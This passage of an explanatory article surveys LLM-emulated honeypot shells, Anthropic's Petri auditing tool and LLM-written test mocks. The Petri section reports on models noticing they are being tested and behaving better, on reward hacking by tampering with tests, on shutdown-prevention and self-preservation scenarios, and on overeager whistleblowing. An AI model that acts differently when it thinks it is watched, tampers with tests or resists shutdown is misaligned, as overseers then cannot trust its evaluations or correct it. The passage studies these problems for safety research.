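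When the history reaches the model's limit of 16,000 tokens, the program deletes it, and any files the intruder created disappear with it. Resending the history is also expensive. In the researchers' experiment, text sent to the model accounted for $4.99 of the $5.29 total cost.

*LLMHoney* (Malhotra, 2025) keeps a record of files, directories and running processes outside the model and adds it to the model's prompt. It answers common commands instantly from a list of saved replies and passes only the rest to the model. The saved replies, like the saved text in *Web World Models*, can go out of date, for example when an intruder creates a file.

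Malhotra tested 13 models on 138 commands and compared their replies with those of a real shell. The table gives BLEU and cosine similarity on a scale from 0 to 100. Cosine similarity here measures shared words, with more weight on rare ones.

| Model | BLEU | Cosine similarity | Hallucinated replies | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.5 | 40.5 | 12.9% | 3.2 s |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 22.4 | 38.8 | 12.2% | 2.1 s |
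| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.5 | 23.5 | 20.9% | 2.0 s |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 1.5B | 8.2 | 26.8 | 20.9% | 1.3 s |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 6.3 | 23.0 | 7.9% | 3.5 s |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 6.1 | 20.9 | 5.8% | 3.6 s |
| Falcon 3B | 5.9 | 18.8 | 20.9% | 3.2 s |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2.7 | 17.0 | 25.9% | 0.5 s |
| StableLM Zephyr 3B | 2.1 | 12.8 | 7.9% | 3.4 s |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.6 | 16.1 | 15.8% | 0.9 s |
| CodeGemma 2B | 1.5 | 7.9 | 24.5% | 9.9 s |
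| SmolLM2 360M | 1.0 | 13.0 | 18.7% | 3.1 s |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 0.1 | 9.8 | 8.6% | 13.1 s |

The similarity scores are low, but two real computers would also give different replies to many of these commands, because they hold different files and run different programs. The hallucination rates are harder to interpret because Malhotra does not explain how hallucinations were counted. DeepSeek's rate was lower than that of Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though DeepSeek's replies shared almost no wording with the real ones.

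Malhotra claims that the honeypot's replies were convincing for the vast majority of inputs when it used the best open models. But no human judged the replies, and the test for success was very lenient. A reply passed if its Jaro-Winkler similarity to the real one, a measure based on matching characters, was above 0.4, and even the worst model averaged 0.45.

Most of the models took two to four seconds per command. Malhotra considers this delay borderline noticeable, since some real commands are slow too. The models are small or old by 2026 standards, so newer ones may well be faster and more accurate. The tests took place in a laboratory, mostly with isolated commands, so they are weak evidence that the stored file system keeps a long session consistent.

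### Twelve people who knew it was a decoy

Sladić and colleagues asked 12 cybersecurity researchers to use shelLM and told them it was a honeypot. The participants had to say whether each of shelLM's replies helped them recognise it as a honeypot, and why. Three Linux experts then checked the 226 replies.

| | Experts: realistic | Experts: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants: realistic | 167 | 1 |
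| Participants: suspicious | 17 | 41 |

The paper's headline figure of 0.90 is the share of realistic replies that participants accepted, and is easily mistaken for the share of all replies they accepted, which was 74%. Participants also caught 41 of the 42 shelLM replies that the experts considered wrong.

One mistake may be enough to give a honeypot away. Each participant entered about 19 commands on average, and if errors were independent, the chance of seeing no wrong reply in 19 would be

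$$\left(1 - \frac{42}{226}\right)^{19} \approx 0.02.$$

This probably underestimates an ordinary intruder's chance of seeing no errors, because the participants were looking for them. Common commands always produced the expected output. The problems included odd error messages and system files that contradicted each other, which the researchers think may have resulted from the growing history. Participants also suspected some correct replies. One thought a directory contained too few files, although many small systems have no more.

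### Eighty-nine people and two shells

The later experiment, reported in *VelLMes* (Sladić, Valeros and colleagues, 2025), included a real machine for comparison. VelLMes is a set of emulated services that includes shelLM, which by then ran on a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned for the task. Fine-tuning had raised shelLM's score from 7 to 11 out of 12 in an automated test of file handling, navigation and similar tasks within one session.

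The 89 participants were taking a university course in computer security. The researchers randomly connected each participant to a real Ubuntu system (a version of Linux) or to shelLM, and asked them to steal a secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet without being detected. The participants knew that the system might be a honeypot, but not that a language model might be writing the replies. Afterwards, with the terminal hidden, they said which kind of system they thought it was.

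| System | Participants | Thought it was real | Thought it was a honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Ubuntu | 46 | 16 (34.8%) | 30 (65.2%) |
| shelLM | 43 | 13 (30.2%) | 30 (69.8%) |

In the paper's main result, shelLM fooled about 30% of the people who used it, while only 35% of those who used the real Ubuntu system believed it was real. Altogether, 46 of the 89 participants judged their system correctly, which is barely better than guessing. But the experiment was too small to show that the two systems were equally convincing. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 15 percentage points in shelLM's favour to 24 in Ubuntu's.

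The participants' explanations suggest why so many distrusted a real computer. Some said the files had suspiciously tempting names or the task was too easy, so they were judging the files and the task more than the shell. People who recognised shelLM mentioned commands that worked only sometimes, a missing feature and incomplete output. Those who mistook it for a real system said they had tried many commands and seen nothing odd.

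Sladić and colleagues suspect that the warning and the setting made everyone more suspicious. They think that without this bias, closer to half of the participants would have believed that their system was real, with more believers among the Ubuntu users. They admit that this hypothesis would be difficult to test.

Differences in method partly explain the apparent contradiction between the two experiments. In the first, researchers who knew the system was fake judged every reply. In the second, people taking a course had a task to finish and judged an improved model only once, at the end. They may have noticed errors without knowing whether the errors came from a decoy or a badly maintained computer.

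Other studies with human participants are smaller. Bridges and colleagues describe one in which 18 people compared SYNAPSE, a honeypot based on a language model, with a version that used fixed replies. Nearly 80% found the language model version more realistic, but this is a much easier test than a comparison with a real computer. In another study, four security professionals attacked a real server and an emulated one called LIMBOSH, without knowing beforehand that either was a honeypot. They rated the emulated server as fairly realistic, but four people are too few for a reliable estimate. In *SBASH* (2025), nine people used an emulated shell for five minutes. Their complaints included slow replies and missing ordinary command-line conveniences.

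### On the open internet

Sladić and colleagues ran ten copies of shelLM on the internet for five days in February 2025. They recorded 2,825 sessions, of which 151 were usable, and reported that 98.91% of the replies to 276 commands were correct.

This figure covers a narrow range of behaviour. Of the 151 sessions, 150 came from three kinds of automated attack, which installed malicious software, tried to change a password or transferred a file. A script that sends its commands and disconnects is also a poor test of realism. The single human intruder entered seven commands and received six correct replies. The total of 276 excludes these seven commands, but including them would lower the result only to 98.6%.

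In a three-week trial of HoneyLLM, another honeypot that uses a language model, Bridges and colleagues report an average of 5.83 commands per session with the best model and 2.96 with Cowrie. These averages exclude simple scanning, which made up 99.2% of all activity.

*HoneyGPT* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presented a honeypot based on ChatGPT, with prompts designed to improve its memory of a session. According to Bridges and colleagues, the honeypot ran beside Cowrie for four weeks and recorded six attack techniques that Cowrie did not. Both trials suggest that language models help honeypots collect more information. But a longer session doesn't prove that anyone believed the machine was real, since a script may continue only because its last command didn't fail.

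### Three commands in a row

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) published the most recent test of consistency, *ReconPotBench*. They wrote 1,032 sequences of three related commands and recorded a real Linux computer's replies. They then used GPT-5.4 mini to judge whether each emulated reply matched the real one in meaning and form, whether the three replies were consistent, and how useful they would be to an intruder.

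| System | First reply realistic | Second reply realistic | Third reply realistic | Session consistent | Usefulness (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowrie | 21% | 15% | 15% | 45% | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 33% | 19% | 11% | 3.24 |
| GPT-5.1 | 35% | 33% | 22% | 15% | 2.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33% | 35% | 22% | 16% | 2.94 |
| SecGPT-1.5B | 15% | 14% | 7% | 21% | 1.20 |

SecGPT-1.5B, a small security model, was the most consistent of the language models, but its replies were among the least useful. Cowrie was more consistent than SecGPT and less useful. A system that gives little information has fewer chances to contradict itself, so the consistency scores don't show that Cowrie or SecGPT has a better memory than Claude.

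The test may also exaggerate the inconsistency, because the commands were fixed in advance and may refer to something that never appeared in the emulator's replies. For example, the first reply might give one name for a network connection, while the next command uses the connection's name on the real computer. A human intruder would use the name on the screen. However, the replies tended to become less realistic even within a session of only three commands.

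*HydraPoT* (Saengtong, Janpuangtong and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that explicitly stores the state of the simulated computer, which no system in *ReconPotBench* does. The program sends each command to Cowrie, to a small local model or to a larger cloud model, depending on how much the command would change. It keeps a shared record of the current directory, files, installed software, users, security settings and services, and adds this record to the language models' prompts.

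The researchers tested 29 pairs of commands in which a different system handled each command and the second reply depended on the first command. Without the shared record, the second reply was consistent with the first command between 15% and 79% of the time, depending on the systems involved. With the record, it was always consistent.

Part of this improvement was inevitable, because without the record the second system had no information about the first command. The test also covers only one step. The program updates its record from the emulated replies, so it can store an error as fact, as can also happen in *ParaAgent*'s cache.

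### Correct replies without effects

Bridges and colleagues compare the known weaknesses of honeypots with the improvements language models can offer. The models make a decoy's contents more varied and believable and can respond to commands nobody anticipated. This removes some of the repetitive behaviour that makes fixed-reply honeypots easy to recognise.

Simulated shells still have three weaknesses. The model takes time to generate a reply, and the delay may not match a real computer's. Long sessions produce contradictions, although keeping better records of the shell's state can reduce them. The most fundamental problem is that the model only writes text. It can output a message that a download succeeded or a program started, but nothing has been downloaded and no program is running. A better model can make these messages more convincing, but it still wouldn't download or run anything.

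For this reason, Bridges and colleagues doubt that simulation alone will fool skilled human intruders, and recommend designing these honeypots for automated attackers that use language models. The VelLMes results, in which people could hardly tell shelLM from Ubuntu, do not necessarily contradict this. The participants worked in a terminal on a web page, and their task required nothing outside it, so they had little reason to look for effects elsewhere, which an experienced intruder would probably do.

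## Simulated tools in safety audits: Petri

A safety audit also places its subject in a simulated system, but the subject is a language model. Researchers may want to know whether an agent would switch off a monitoring program or ignore a client's instructions, but they can't let it try on a working system. Later papers cite ToolEmu (2023) as an early use of emulated tools to find risky agent behaviour. A current example is Petri, released as open-source software in October 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation.

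Petri uses three models. The auditor invents a scenario, plays the user and writes the tool results for the target, which is the model under test. The judge then reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour.

### From a seed instruction to a score

An audit starts with a seed instruction, a researcher's description of the situation to test. In one example from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the auditor plays a partner at a wealth management firm who asks the target for portfolio recommendations. The auditor also invents the client files. One file, `/data/new_mandate.txt`, reveals that from tomorrow the system will have instructions to favour high-risk investments for all clients because these bring in more fees. The audit tests whether the target tries to preserve its current goals.

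According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor next writes the target's system prompt (its standing instructions) and declares some tools, each with a name, a description and a list of parameters but no working code. It then sends the partner's first message and waits for the target to respond.

Suppose the target calls a tool to read the mandate file. The file doesn't exist, so the auditor writes its contents and returns them as the tool's result. If the target then adds a warning to a client's file, the auditor writes a confirmation and has to keep its later replies consistent with the change, because no program has stored it.

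The auditor can roll the conversation back and try a different approach. This removes the later messages from the target's context but not from the auditor's. The auditor can therefore learn from a failed attempt, but it might also mention a file that the target created only in the discarded version.

After the audit, the judge scores the target from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as deceiving the user and self-preservation, and cites the messages that support each score. It also rates how realistic the scenario was and whether the auditor carried it out properly. Meridian Labs recommends checking these ratings before trusting the target's scores.

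That advice is sensible because the judge has only the transcript. Suppose the target saves the warning and truthfully tells the partner so, but the auditor later returns a version of the file without it. The judge could then score an honest report as a lie. With a real file system, a researcher could check the file itself.

### Fourteen models and 111 seeds

For Petri's first release, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Five models each ran every seed as auditor, so each target went through 555 audits. The same five models scored every transcript on 36 dimensions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because they depend heavily on the researchers' choice of seeds.

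As an auditor, Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as if it were the target model in about 10% of its transcripts and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30%.

Anthropic acknowledges that the simulation lacks realism. Early auditors invented tools with vague names like `analyze_documents` and no plausible indication of how they might work. Anthropic changed the auditor's prompt to encourage familiar tools, such as web search and email, but still calls tool realism "imperfect". In one transcript, the messages had dates in 2024, which a model trained on later data could recognise as out of date. The first version of Petri could not run code, so the auditor may also get the results of complex software or large calculations wrong.

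The word "curious" appeared 233 times as often in the simulated users' messages as in a collection of real human chats.

### Remarks about being tested

In about 13% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated assessment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test, according to Fortune (2025). It did so especially when the scenario was unusual. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 makes such remarks significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

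Some of these remarks are about the scenario rather than the tools. In an example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a tool result shows a prescription for ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. A machine will dispense it automatically, and no pharmacist is on duty. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 calls this "a classic agentic safety test" and considers what the correct behaviour for the test would be, which even a perfectly formatted tool result would not have prevented.

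Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore separates two kinds of cue. Task-driven cues come from the situation under test, such as an agent with unusual authority or contradictory goals, and removing them would change the test. Environment-driven cues are faults in the simulation, such as inconsistent tool responses, implausible users or an obviously planted opportunity to misbehave.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) provide the best evidence on particular cues in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, which compares simulated and real coding sessions. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to pick out the test from each pair and examined its reasons, which included code that was "too clean", unrealistic users, artificial pressure and inconsistent tool results. Claude was comparing two finished transcripts, so a target in the middle of an audit may respond to other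 cues.

Counting spoken remarks also misses suspicion the target does not put into words. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used two measures of the model's internal activity and asked the model afterwards how likely it was that the session had been a test. All three measures were high across the audits but agreed only weakly with one another. The follow-up question may also create some of the suspicion it measures, because it prompts the model to look for signs of a test. There is no single reliable figure for how often a target recognises an audit.

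### How recognition biases the result

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or at least differently. Let $q$ be the share of audits that the target recognises, $m_T$ its rate of misconduct in those audits and $m_R$ its rate in the rest. The measured rate is

$$m = q\,m_T + (1-q)\,m_R.$$

Suppose the target misbehaves in 10% of the audits it takes to be real and 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60% of the audits as tests, the measured rate is 5.2%, about half the 10% rate that matters.

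An unconvincing simulation can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In tests of whether models would report wrongdoing to outsiders, some targets tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, although the files explicitly described this as harmless. The surrounding messages included talk of keeping the matter quiet. Anthropic suggests that the models may have treated the scenario as fiction in which exposing the company should come next.

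To measure how much suspicion of being tested affects Mythos 5's behaviour, Anthropic suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with testing and repeated the same 200 scenarios. Comparing audits in which the model voiced suspicion with those in which it didn't would not isolate this effect, because the suspicious ones also tend to involve stranger situations. Suppressing one of three such patterns clearly reduced remarks about testing and increased misaligned behaviour. The largest increases were in accepting claims of authorisation that the model couldn't verify and in bypassing approval steps. Self-preservation and help with weapons remained rare.

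Anthropic describes the increases as modest. Suppressing unrelated patterns, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, sometimes had a comparable effect on misaligned behaviour, so some of the increase may come from disturbing the model, whichever pattern is suppressed. The experiment makes a large hidden bias in these scenarios less likely, but it can't rule one out.

Apollo, an independent evaluator quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception were partly due to its recognising the tests. Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. In the system card, which Willison quotes, Anthropic wrote that the model had often remarked on being tested and that it did not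 trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations of that kind.

### Making the simulation more convincing

Petri 2.0 added a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's messages and tool results before the target receives them. If one seems implausible, the auditor has to rewrite it. The researchers also added specific names, places and background to the seed instructions so the auditor had less to invent.

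On Claude models, the new seeds alone reduced remarks about testing by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so about half of the remarks remained. Anthropic had no concrete evidence of how much unspoken suspicion fell. (In Petri 3, the current version, the classifier is off by default, according to Meridian Labs.)

For most targets, the rate of misaligned behaviour hardly changed. Several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Anthropic concluded from the transcripts that this was probably because some targets missed the opportunity to misbehave, which the more realistic audits introduced later and surrounded with ordinary material. A lower score in a more realistic audit therefore does not necessarily mean better behaviour.

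Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy from. They measured the effect with a "realism win rate", the share of comparisons in which a judge mistakes the audit for the real session. If the judge could not tell them apart, the rate would be about 50%.

In five of the scenarios, the target has to fix code without changing the tests, but one test is impossible to pass. The audit tests for reward hacking, which here means tampering with the test to make it pass. Another scenario gives the target a chance to prevent its own shutdown.

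| Scenario | Change to the audit | Realism win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible test | None | 4.6% |
| Impossible test | Real prompts, tools and code | 32.8% |
| Shutdown | Real materials | near 0% |
| Shutdown | More detailed seed instruction | 15.0% |
| Shutdown | Both | 19.3% |

Real materials helped a great deal in an ordinary coding task but hardly at all in the shutdown scenario, where the situation itself revealed that it was a test. The measure can also wrongly count a session as simulated because its content is unusual. When the judge compared pairs of real sessions, it tended to pick the ones with harmful requests as the tests.

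With real codebases, the judge was much less likely to flag a transcript as too clean, but slightly more likely to flag inconsistent tool results. The researchers think a larger, more complicated environment is harder for the auditor to keep track of. Real codebases make each reply more plausible, but they also contain more facts that the auditor can contradict.

The extra realism did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the tests. This is mildly reassuring about earlier audits of that behaviour. But the judge still identified the audit about two-thirds of the time, and a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a session is real.

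The researchers also had the auditor roll back and rewrite its message whenever the target remarked on being tested. This reduced the remarks, but the researchers became less enthusiastic about the method. One problem is that repeating an audit until the target stops mentioning its suspicion may select for runs in which the target suspects a test but doesn't say so, as much as for runs that are more realistic.

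A newer add-on, Dish, places the target inside the software of a real coding agent such as Claude Code. The target gets that agent's real system prompt and tool definitions, so the auditor no longer invents the tools. According to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*, the auditor still writes most of the tool results and replaces details such as the working directory when they would contradict its story.

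### Breadth first, then a real sandbox

Despite these problems, simulation lets researchers test far more situations than they could build by hand. The Petri 2.0 release included 181 seed instructions, and Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5 used about 2,900 sessions. Like other live emulators, the auditor needs only a short description to start. Anthropic presents Petri as a quick way to find behaviour that deserves closer study, not as a substitute for careful human review.

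This is a good argument for using simulation to search for misbehaviour. If a target tampers with a safeguard in one of 500 simulated scenarios, researchers learn where to look, even if some of the tool results were implausible. It is a weaker argument for trusting an audit that finds no problems, because the target might have behaved well because it recognised that the scenarios were simulated.

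To check a finding, researchers can rebuild the scenario in a sandbox, an isolated computer where the tools really run. For the wealth management audit, they would create the client files and the mandate, give the target working file access, and send the same opening message. They would repeat the run many times, since one transcript may be a fluke, and check the files and logs to see what the target changed. If the misconduct disappears, the auditor's replies or pressure may have caused it in the original audit.

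They should also rebuild a random sample of scenarios in which the target behaved well, because checking only the flagged transcripts can reveal false alarms but not misconduct that the simulation failed to bring out.

Petri supports some of this. Meridian Labs' *Auditor Tools* provides code that lets the auditor run the target's query on a real database and return the rows, or send a request to a working web service. The database keeps the state, while the auditor still plays the user and directs the scenario. This takes much less work than building a whole company, and it uses real execution where consistency matters most.

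For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared three kinds of audit: fully simulated audits, invented scenarios in a real coding environment, and audits based on real coding sessions. The audits based on real sessions produced the least sign that the model recognised it was being tested. On one measure of the model's internal activity, they were comparable to actual use, but on the other two the model still distinguished them from it. Those audits had more realistic tasks and surroundings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of real tool results.

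Running the tools for real also doesn't remove the cues that come from the task itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) improved the software around its tests and found that models, when asked, could still reliably distinguish the tests from harmless real use. Anthropic suggests that some situations may be so strange that a model would suspect a test even if they really happened. In that case, its suspicion during an audit would matter less, because it would behave the same way in reality. Anthropic can't yet tell whether this is true, because it has no reliable source of real transcripts with comparably high stakes.

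## Mocks and stubs written by language models

A test of a shop's checkout code needs something to act as the payment service. The real service might charge a card, take several seconds to answer or be down for maintenance. A real database is also inconvenient because it must hold the right records before every test. Programmers therefore often give the code a stand-in that answers immediately and always in the same way. Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*, cite an earlier finding that 83% of tests with stand-ins use them because the real component is hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable.

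Like emulators, stand-ins can produce rare failures on demand. Meszaros (2007), whose book on test code supplied much of the vocabulary, calls a stand-in that injects errors a "saboteur".

### Dummies, stubs, spies, mocks and fakes

Meszaros's general term is "test double", and he distinguishes five kinds.

| Kind | What it does | Example in a test of checkout code |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy | Fills a required slot and does nothing | `checkout(cart, logger=object())` |
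| Stub | Returns a fixed answer | `bank.authorize.return_value = True` |
| Spy | Records calls for the test to inspect later | `mailer.send = sent_messages.append` |
| Mock | Expects certain calls and fails the test if they don't come | `flexmock(bank).should_receive("authorize").once()` |
| Fake | Works, but in a simplified way | `bank = InMemoryBank({"card-001": 200})` |

An example from Ning and colleagues shows why a programmer might want a mock as well as a stub. A function may try to authorise a payment up to three times, but should retry only after a timeout. A faulty version authorises the same payment again after a success. If the stub times out once and then approves, the correct and faulty versions both report success, and only the mock reveals the fault, by checking that the function made exactly two calls.

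People use these names differently. According to *Mocks, Fakes, Stubs and Dummies*, other authors have called Meszaros's stub a fake, a dummy or a mock. Many programmers call all five "mocks".

### Written once, or one reply at a time

A mock is ordinary code in the project. A reviewer can read the line that returns `True`, and the reply is the same on every run. A live emulator, like those for web APIs, generates its reply only when the call arrives, so nobody can review the reply beforehand, but it can answer calls that nobody planned for. Such an emulator is closest to a fake, and The Clean Code Blog (2014) counts simulators as fakes.

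*MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) tested a live emulator on 110 scenarios from three small systems of connected services and compared its replies with those of the running services. One payment service declines charges above $100. Tools that replay or imitate recorded traffic approved a charge of $100.01 because the recordings contained no refusals. The emulator, which had the service's code in its prompt, declined the charge. On average, it returned the right values in 93% of scenarios, compared with 7% for the best traffic-based tool.

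The scenarios favoured the emulator because Zhang chose to focus on errors, limits and other behaviour that recordings seldom contain. The comparison also omits the most obvious alternative, a fake that a language model writes once from the same source code. Such a fake could also include the $100 limit, and would respond in milliseconds instead of 1.5 to 3 seconds.

### What the model knows about the service

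A language model can write a mock from source code, from an API description or from recorded traffic.

The service's own source code is the best basis for a mock because it contains the service's rules. Often, though, the model has only the code that calls the service, which shows the responses the caller is written to handle but not what the service does.

An API description lists the permitted requests and the format of the replies. *LLM-Generated Microservice Implementations from RESTful API Definitions* (2025) presents a system that uses a model to turn such a description into a complete server with its own database code. The server is meant for real use, but the same approach could produce a fake for tests. However, descriptions often omit business rules. Zhang points out that a mock generated from the description alone would approve every correctly formatted payment, whatever the card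 or amount.

Recorded traffic contains real values, but only for requests that someone has already made.

Zhang measured how much each kind of information helped the live emulator. The results are also a useful guide for mocks, because a model writing a mock would have the same information.

| Information in the prompt | Right structure | Right values too |
|---|---|---|
| Service's code, caller's code and traffic summary | 98% | 92% |
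| Service's code only | 97% | 75% |
| Caller's code, traffic summary and one example reply per type of request | 77% | 40% |
| Caller's code and traffic summary | 33% | 18% |
| Caller's code only | 35% | 16% |
| Traffic summary only | 18% | 7% |

The traffic summaries gave only the types of request and how often each succeeded or failed, which explains why they helped so little. Stronger models hardly made up for the missing information. Zhang gave two of them the 90 scenarios that the emulator had failed when it did not have the service's code, and between them they fixed 11.

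### Compiling, matching and catching faults

To evaluate mocks written by language models, Ning and colleagues assembled 165 sets of tests for code from Java and Python projects, removed the mocks and had models write new ones. The researchers wrote the 106 Python sets themselves and added checks to most of the 59 existing Java sets. Six models worked from the prompt alone. Three coding agents, all running on DeepSeek-v4-pro, could also read the project and run the tests, but the researchers had removed the code of the components the mocks were meant to replace.

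The researchers broke each generated stand-in and its original into records to measure how well they matched. A stub's record has five parts, all of which have to match: the object, the method, the arguments, the kind of response and the value returned. They then calculated an $F_1$ score, the overlap measure that ZeroSearch used as its reward, by counting matching records instead of matching words.

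The table gives average results in per cent.

| Measure | Java, models alone | Java, agents | Python, models alone | Python, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code compiles | 78 | 81 | 97 | 87 |
| Tests pass | 56 | 81 | 87 | 86 |
| Right component replaced ($F_1$) | 78 | 84 | 84 | 82 |
| Stubs match ($F_1$) | 62 | 69 | 68 | 49 |
| Checks on calls match ($F_1$) | 62 | 62 | 72 | 45 |

The agents' advantage in Java is larger than these averages suggest. DeepSeek alone passed 44% of the Java tests, and the three agents built on it passed 71% to 89%. When an agent failed, it had usually run out of time. (The software saved an agent's work only once all the tests passed, so nearly everything the agents delivered was bound to run.)

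Stubs that passed the tests did not necessarily return matching values. In Python, DeepSeek on its own scored 64 for the values its stubs returned, while the agents scored about 50, possibly because an agent can stop as soon as the tests pass, and many different values will make a test pass. More time let the agents finish somewhat more tests but did not improve the match.

The return value was also the hardest part of a stub for the models working alone. In Python, GPT-5.5 scored 88 for choosing the right method to replace but 72 for the return value. Some mismatches with the original value are harmless, because a test may work just as well with a $20 payment as with a $30 one. The original is also a mock, so even a perfect score would not show that the real component behaves the same way.

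To test whether the mocks caught faults, the researchers made small changes to the code under test, such as repeating a call, dropping one or altering an argument. They kept only faults that the original checks on calls had caught and the tests' other checks had missed. The agents' mocks were not consistently better at catching these faults than those written by the models alone. All of the faults were in how the code calls a service, not in what it assumes the service sends back.

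### How often coding agents add mocks

In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) studied mocks in working projects. From 114,098 active GitHub repositories, they selected 2,168 in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript that had configuration files for Claude Code, GitHub Copilot or Cursor. They then examined all 1,254,878 commits made to these repositories in 2025.

The researchers searched each commit's author and co-author fields for the names of coding agents, because a configuration file doesn't show who wrote a commit. They found 48,563 agent commits in 1,219 repositories. They checked 500 of these by hand, and all were correctly labeled as agent commits. This check cannot reveal agent commits that the search missed, such as those where a developer committed an agent's code under their own name.

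A commit counted as adding a mock if it introduced a new name containing "mock", "stub", "spy", "fake", "dummy" or a few related terms into a test file. This rule was correct for 94 of 100 commits checked by hand.

| | Agent commits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| All | 48,563 | 1,206,315 |
| Change tests | 11,035 (23%) | 158,326 (13%) |
| Add mocks to tests | 3,934 (36% of those that change tests) | 40,966 (26% of those that change tests) |

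The paper's abstract mistakenly describes the 36% and 26% as shares of all commits. The correct shares are 8.1% and 3.4%.

The gap is smaller when agents and other authors work on the same project. In 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 36% for agents and 28% for other authors. In 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the medians were 27% and 24%, a difference the researchers consider negligible. For repositories created in 2025, the published counts imply shares of 34% and 29%. So part of the overall gap seems to come from the kinds of projects in which people use agents.

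Hora and Robbes also compared the kinds of stand-in in the 496 repositories where an agent had added at least one.

| Kind, judged by name | Repositories where agents used it | Repositories where others used it |
|---|---|---|
| Mock | 95% | 91% |
| Spy | 33% | 51% |
| Fake | 32% | 57% |
| Dummy | 19% | 40% |

Stubs were also among the least common kinds for both groups. The researchers conclude that agents use less variety, but the evidence is weak. An object named `mock_bank` counts as a mock even if it only returns a fixed answer. One commit is also enough for a kind to count in a repository, so the group with more commits is likely to show more variety. In the repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the median was one mock commit by agents and 12 by others.

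A study of commits can't answer the question in the paper's title, because it counts mocks without establishing whether the real component would have been practical to use, whether the mock behaves like it, or whether the test would catch a fault. The paper also doesn't adjust for commit size, although a larger commit has more chances to include a mock.

A high rate of mocking may also reflect good instructions. In Home Assistant, a home automation project, 61 of the agents' 87 test commits added mocks, and the project tells its agents to mock external APIs. Another project, browser-use, forbids mocking anything except language models, and only five of its agent commits add mocks.

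### Cents and dollars

Suppose a payment service reports amounts in cents, so a charge of $49.99 comes back as 4999. A language model that assumes dollars writes both the code for a receipt and its test:

```python
def receipt(client, charge_id):
    charge = client.get_charge(charge_id)
    return f"You paid ${charge['amount']:.2f}"

def test_receipt():
    client = Mock()
    client.get_charge.return_value = {"amount": 49.99}
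    assert receipt(client, "ch_1") == "You paid $49.99"
```

The test passes and runs every line of the function. With the real service, the customer's receipt would read "You paid $4999.00".

Checking the calls wouldn't help, because the code requests the right charge exactly once. Comparing against a developer's mock would help only if the developer knew about the cents.

The test misses the error because the same misunderstanding produced the code and the mock. If $p$ is the chance that the code has the wrong unit, and $c$ is the chance that the mock then has the same wrong unit, the chance of an undetected error is $pc$. Suppose $p$ is 5%. If someone else writes the mock from the service's documentation and has a 5% chance of making the same error, $pc$ is 0.25%. If the model that wrote the code also writes the mock and repeats its mistake 90% of the time, $pc$ is 4.5%, and the test catches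 only 10% of these errors.

### Checking the mock against a contract

The remedy is to compare the mock's assumptions with the real service. In contract testing, the caller's developers write down the requests their code will send and the responses it depends on. Tools such as Pact and Spring Cloud Contract then test whether the service meets this contract.

In the receipt example, the contract would specify that a request for charge `ch_1` returns an amount of 49.99. The check sends that request to the service, or to a test version of it that holds a known charge of $49.99. The service returns 4999, so the check fails, and the developer corrects both the mock and the code.

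Checking a mock against a contract works only if the contract is specific enough. Suppose an API returns amounts in cents, so a $49.99 charge should appear as 4999, but the mock returns 49.99. A check that the amount is a number would pass. A check for a whole number would catch this error, but it would miss a mock that returns 50 for a $50 charge. To catch both errors, the contract needs to specify the exact amount for a known charge.

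Even an exact contract covers only the cases someone put in it. A contract whose only example is a $20 charge would not reveal that Zhang's payment service declines charges above $100. Developers also have to repeat the check when the service changes, because the mock will not change with it.

*Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* (2026) suggests a way to automate part of this work. Its tool, MockMill, extracts what existing mocks assume about a component and has a language model use this to write tests of the real one. A test based on the 49.99 would fail, which would expose the faulty mock. However, MockMill also repairs its tests until they run successfully. If a repair changed the expected amount to 4999, the test would pass and the mock would remain wrong, so a developer should look at such failures before the tool repairs the tests.

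### What a passing test is evidence for

A test with a mock runs the code, whereas SWE-World predicts test verdicts. The test's result is good evidence about that code if the real service replies as the mock does. Using a mock is not deceptive if it is clearly named and stays in the test files, where any reviewer can find it.

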